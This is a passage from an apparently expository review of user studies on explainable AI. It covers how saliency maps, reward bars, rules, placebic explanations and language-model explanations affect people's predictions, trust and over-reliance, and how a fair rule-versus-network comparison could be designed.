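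Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, had less success with a trained agent. Their 124 participants, who had never studied artificial intelligence, watched an agent play a strategy game in which it chose one of four objects to attack, such as an enemy fort or tank. Before each of 14 choices, participants predicted what the agent would attack. Afterwards, one group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing the parts of the agent's predicted reward, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

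At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who had seen both kinds of explanation did significantly better than people who had seen neither. The bars and the maps also seemed to teach different things:

- **Reward bars.** Most people who mentioned that the agent was trying to maximise its score had seen the bars. So had all eight people who noticed a fault in its predictions. The agent expected penalties for damaging its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, because during training it had sometimes attacked its own side at random.
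- **Saliency maps.** Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die had seen the maps.

But the explanations didn't reliably help people predict the agent. Accuracy varied widely from one choice to the next, and no group improved over time. On two choices where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did worse than random guessing. On three others, people who had seen both kinds of explanation did worst and people who had seen neither did best. Someone without explanations could correctly guess that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while people with both kinds tried to take everything into account. The group with both kinds also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

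The reward bars were faithful, and a person could learn from them that the agent weighed damage to its enemies against damage to its friends, and describe this correctly. But to predict the agent's next choice, the person would have had to estimate the bars that a neural network would produce for a new situation. The systems in Lim's study were probably easier to predict because a "why" answer gave people a condition they could apply again. The results may therefore differ more because of how complicated the agents were than because of the kind of explanation.

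Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested prediction and trust separately in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a model. Some could see how the model added up its factors, while others saw only its prediction. People were better at predicting the model's output when they could see its workings and it used few factors. However, they did not follow its advice more closely, and they were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded them.

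### Accepting right and wrong advice

Joint performance can improve even if an explanation makes people worse at spotting mistakes. Suppose a program gives a person advice on 100 yes-or-no decisions. If the person rejects wrong advice, the decision is right. Suppose also that explanations make the person more willing to accept all advice, with these results:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right decisions if the program is right 80 times | Right decisions if the program is right 60 times |
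|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 80% | 50% | 64 + 10 = 74 | 48 + 20 = 68 |
| With explanations | 90% | 70% | 72 + 6 = 78 | 54 + 12 = 66 |

With the better program, explanations appear to help, although the person now accepts 70% of its mistakes. The improved score of 78 is still lower than the 80 the person would get by accepting everything. With the worse program, the same change in behaviour does harm. A study that reports only joint performance can't show whether explanations helped people judge the advice or just made them more likely to accept it.

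In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using AI models about as accurate as the participants. More than 1,500 people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from an American law school entrance test. Some people saw the model's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The model's help improved people's results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong.

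*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa et al., 2021) compared two types of explanation. The 45 participants chose insulin doses for an imaginary person with diabetes, with advice from a program. One group received the rule behind the advice, another received an example of a similar situation, and a third received no explanation. The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. But neither rules nor examples led to better choices of dose, and both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

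The amount of detail can also matter. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Adrian Bussone and others on programs that advise doctors. Very detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the program too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this but reduced trust.

Some of this trust has little to do with what an explanation contains. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to go first at a photocopier. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed when given no reason. About 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing, and about as many agreed when given a real reason. When the request was larger, the empty reason didn't help.

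Malin Eiband and colleagues ran a similar test with a program that recommends food in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people saw real explanations, empty ones, or none, and the empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. With about ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference, and people may be harder to satisfy when more is at stake, as they were in the photocopier study. Still, a rise in trust is poor evidence that an explanation informed people.

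### Explanations that people can check

Explanations can make people trust an AI too much, but they can also help people catch its mistakes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 731 people to find the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. When the mazes were hard and the explanation made the suggested exit easier to check, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. If reading the explanation takes as much work as solving the maze, they may as well accept the answer or solve the maze themselves.

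This probably accounts for much of the conflict with Bansal's study. A reader can check whether a route through a maze crosses a wall. Highlighting the word "crisp" in a beer review shows what influenced the model, but the reader still has to decide whether the whole review is positive. Many other faithful reasons also leave the reader to judge whether the answer is right. "The patient is under eight" is a true account of why MYCIN avoided tetracycline, and a doctor can check the patient's age, but not whether the rule is right for this patient.

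Dodge and colleagues give an example of a reason that people can check by waiting. They adapted a US Army debriefing method. Participants say what they think an agent should do, watch it play three rounds of a game based on *StarCraft II*, and describe what happened and why. They then see the agent's explanation and, in the first of two studies, say whether they would let it make such decisions for them.

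One version of the explanation showed only the value the agent gave to each action, while another showed the sequences of moves it expected to follow. The second version let participants compare the agent's forecast with what happened next and see when it was wrong. These studies were qualitative, so they don't establish how much the method improves people's judgement. But a forecast gives people a way to find a fault in the agent's reasoning even when its choice looks sensible.

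### When a language model writes the explanation

Language models write more fluently than older explainers, and recent studies suggest that this makes misplaced reliance worse. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. People relied more on both right and wrong answers when the model gave supporting details. They relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or the explanation contradicted itself.

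Both exceptions fit the results from the mazes. A source gives people something to check, and a contradiction is a warning they can see without checking anything. If developers trained a model to give more consistent explanations without making its answers more accurate, people would lose that warning.

The length of an explanation can also mislead people. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence, people judged its accuracy better and could better tell right answers from wrong ones. Wording such as "I'm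 not sure about this" improved people's reliance on the answers more than additional detail did, even though it gives no reason for the answer.

People have trouble with chains of thought too. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), Mosh Levy and colleagues tested whether readers could tell which earlier step in a model's reasoning had influenced a later one. They determined the right answers by changing steps and observing the effect. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A chain of thought reads like an argument, so people assume that each step depends on the steps that would logically support it, but the model may have used those steps differently.

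Explanations improved predictions in Zhang's and Mayne's studies. But Zhang's readers couldn't reliably spot false statements, and Mayne's predictors were language models, which can read thousands of explanations without getting tired or running out of time, a difficulty Anderson's participants faced.

### What the pooled results show

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), by Max Schemmer and colleagues, combined the results of earlier experiments. People performed better when they saw an AI model's predictions with explanations than when they worked alone. But they did no better than people who saw the predictions without explanations, so the benefit apparently came from the predictions.

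A larger analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), covered 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. When the people were more accurate than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone, perhaps because those people were better at deciding when to follow the AI.

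These averages combine different tasks, such as mazes and medical decisions, and different types of explanation, such as rules and heat maps, so they can hide explanations that work well in one setting and badly in another. Anderson and colleagues warn that opposite effects in different situations can also cancel out within a single experiment. Still, the averages make it unreasonable to assume that adding an explanation will improve people's decisions.

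Some of the remaining disagreement comes from what the studies measured. Ye and Johnson found an increase in acceptance, which counts as a success if acceptance is the aim. Bansal's participants showed a similar increase, but the researchers treated it as a problem. Participants' expertise may also matter, since an auditor knows more about auditing than an online participant knows about law school tests. Very few of these experiments used experts making real decisions, so it is hard to say how much expertise matters.

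### Comparing rules with a trained agent

None of these studies compares a rule-based agent with a trained one on equal terms. Some come close by holding part of the comparison fixed:

- Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed or hid the workings of the same model, so they tested the value of readable workings but not of a different kind of agent.
- *Rules or Weights?* compares a decision tree with a weighted sum. Both are surrogates, so neither is the mechanism that made the decision.
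- Dodge and colleagues used one agent for both of their explanations and hid part of its search to produce the simpler version.

Results from different studies, such as those for Lim's "why" answers and Anderson's reward bars, are hard to compare because the agents did different things in different worlds. One agent might be easier to predict than another even without an explanation. In Anderson's study, at least 75% of the people who saw no explanations correctly predicted four of the agent's 14 choices.

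A fair experiment would need a set of rules and a neural network that do the same task equally well. Bastani's decision tree for *Pong* and the network it copied would be candidates, although the tree is large enough that people would find it tedious to read. The two agents should make the same choice in most situations and differ in some, so that people can't predict them correctly just by guessing what a sensible agent would do. Each agent would explain its choices by the most faithful method available for it, in answers of similar length. Some participants would see no explanations, to show how predictable each agent is without them.

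The agents would also have to make mistakes that are about equally easy to spot. Otherwise the experiment could measure satisfaction and prediction, but not whether people rely on the agent when they should. This may be the hardest condition to meet. A rule usually fails in situations its author didn't foresee, and a person who reads the rule might notice what is missing. A network can fail for reasons nobody recognises, so making its mistakes as easy to spot as the rule's could remove one of the differences the experiment is meant to measure. One solution would be to run the comparison twice, first with matched mistakes and then with each agent's natural mistakes.
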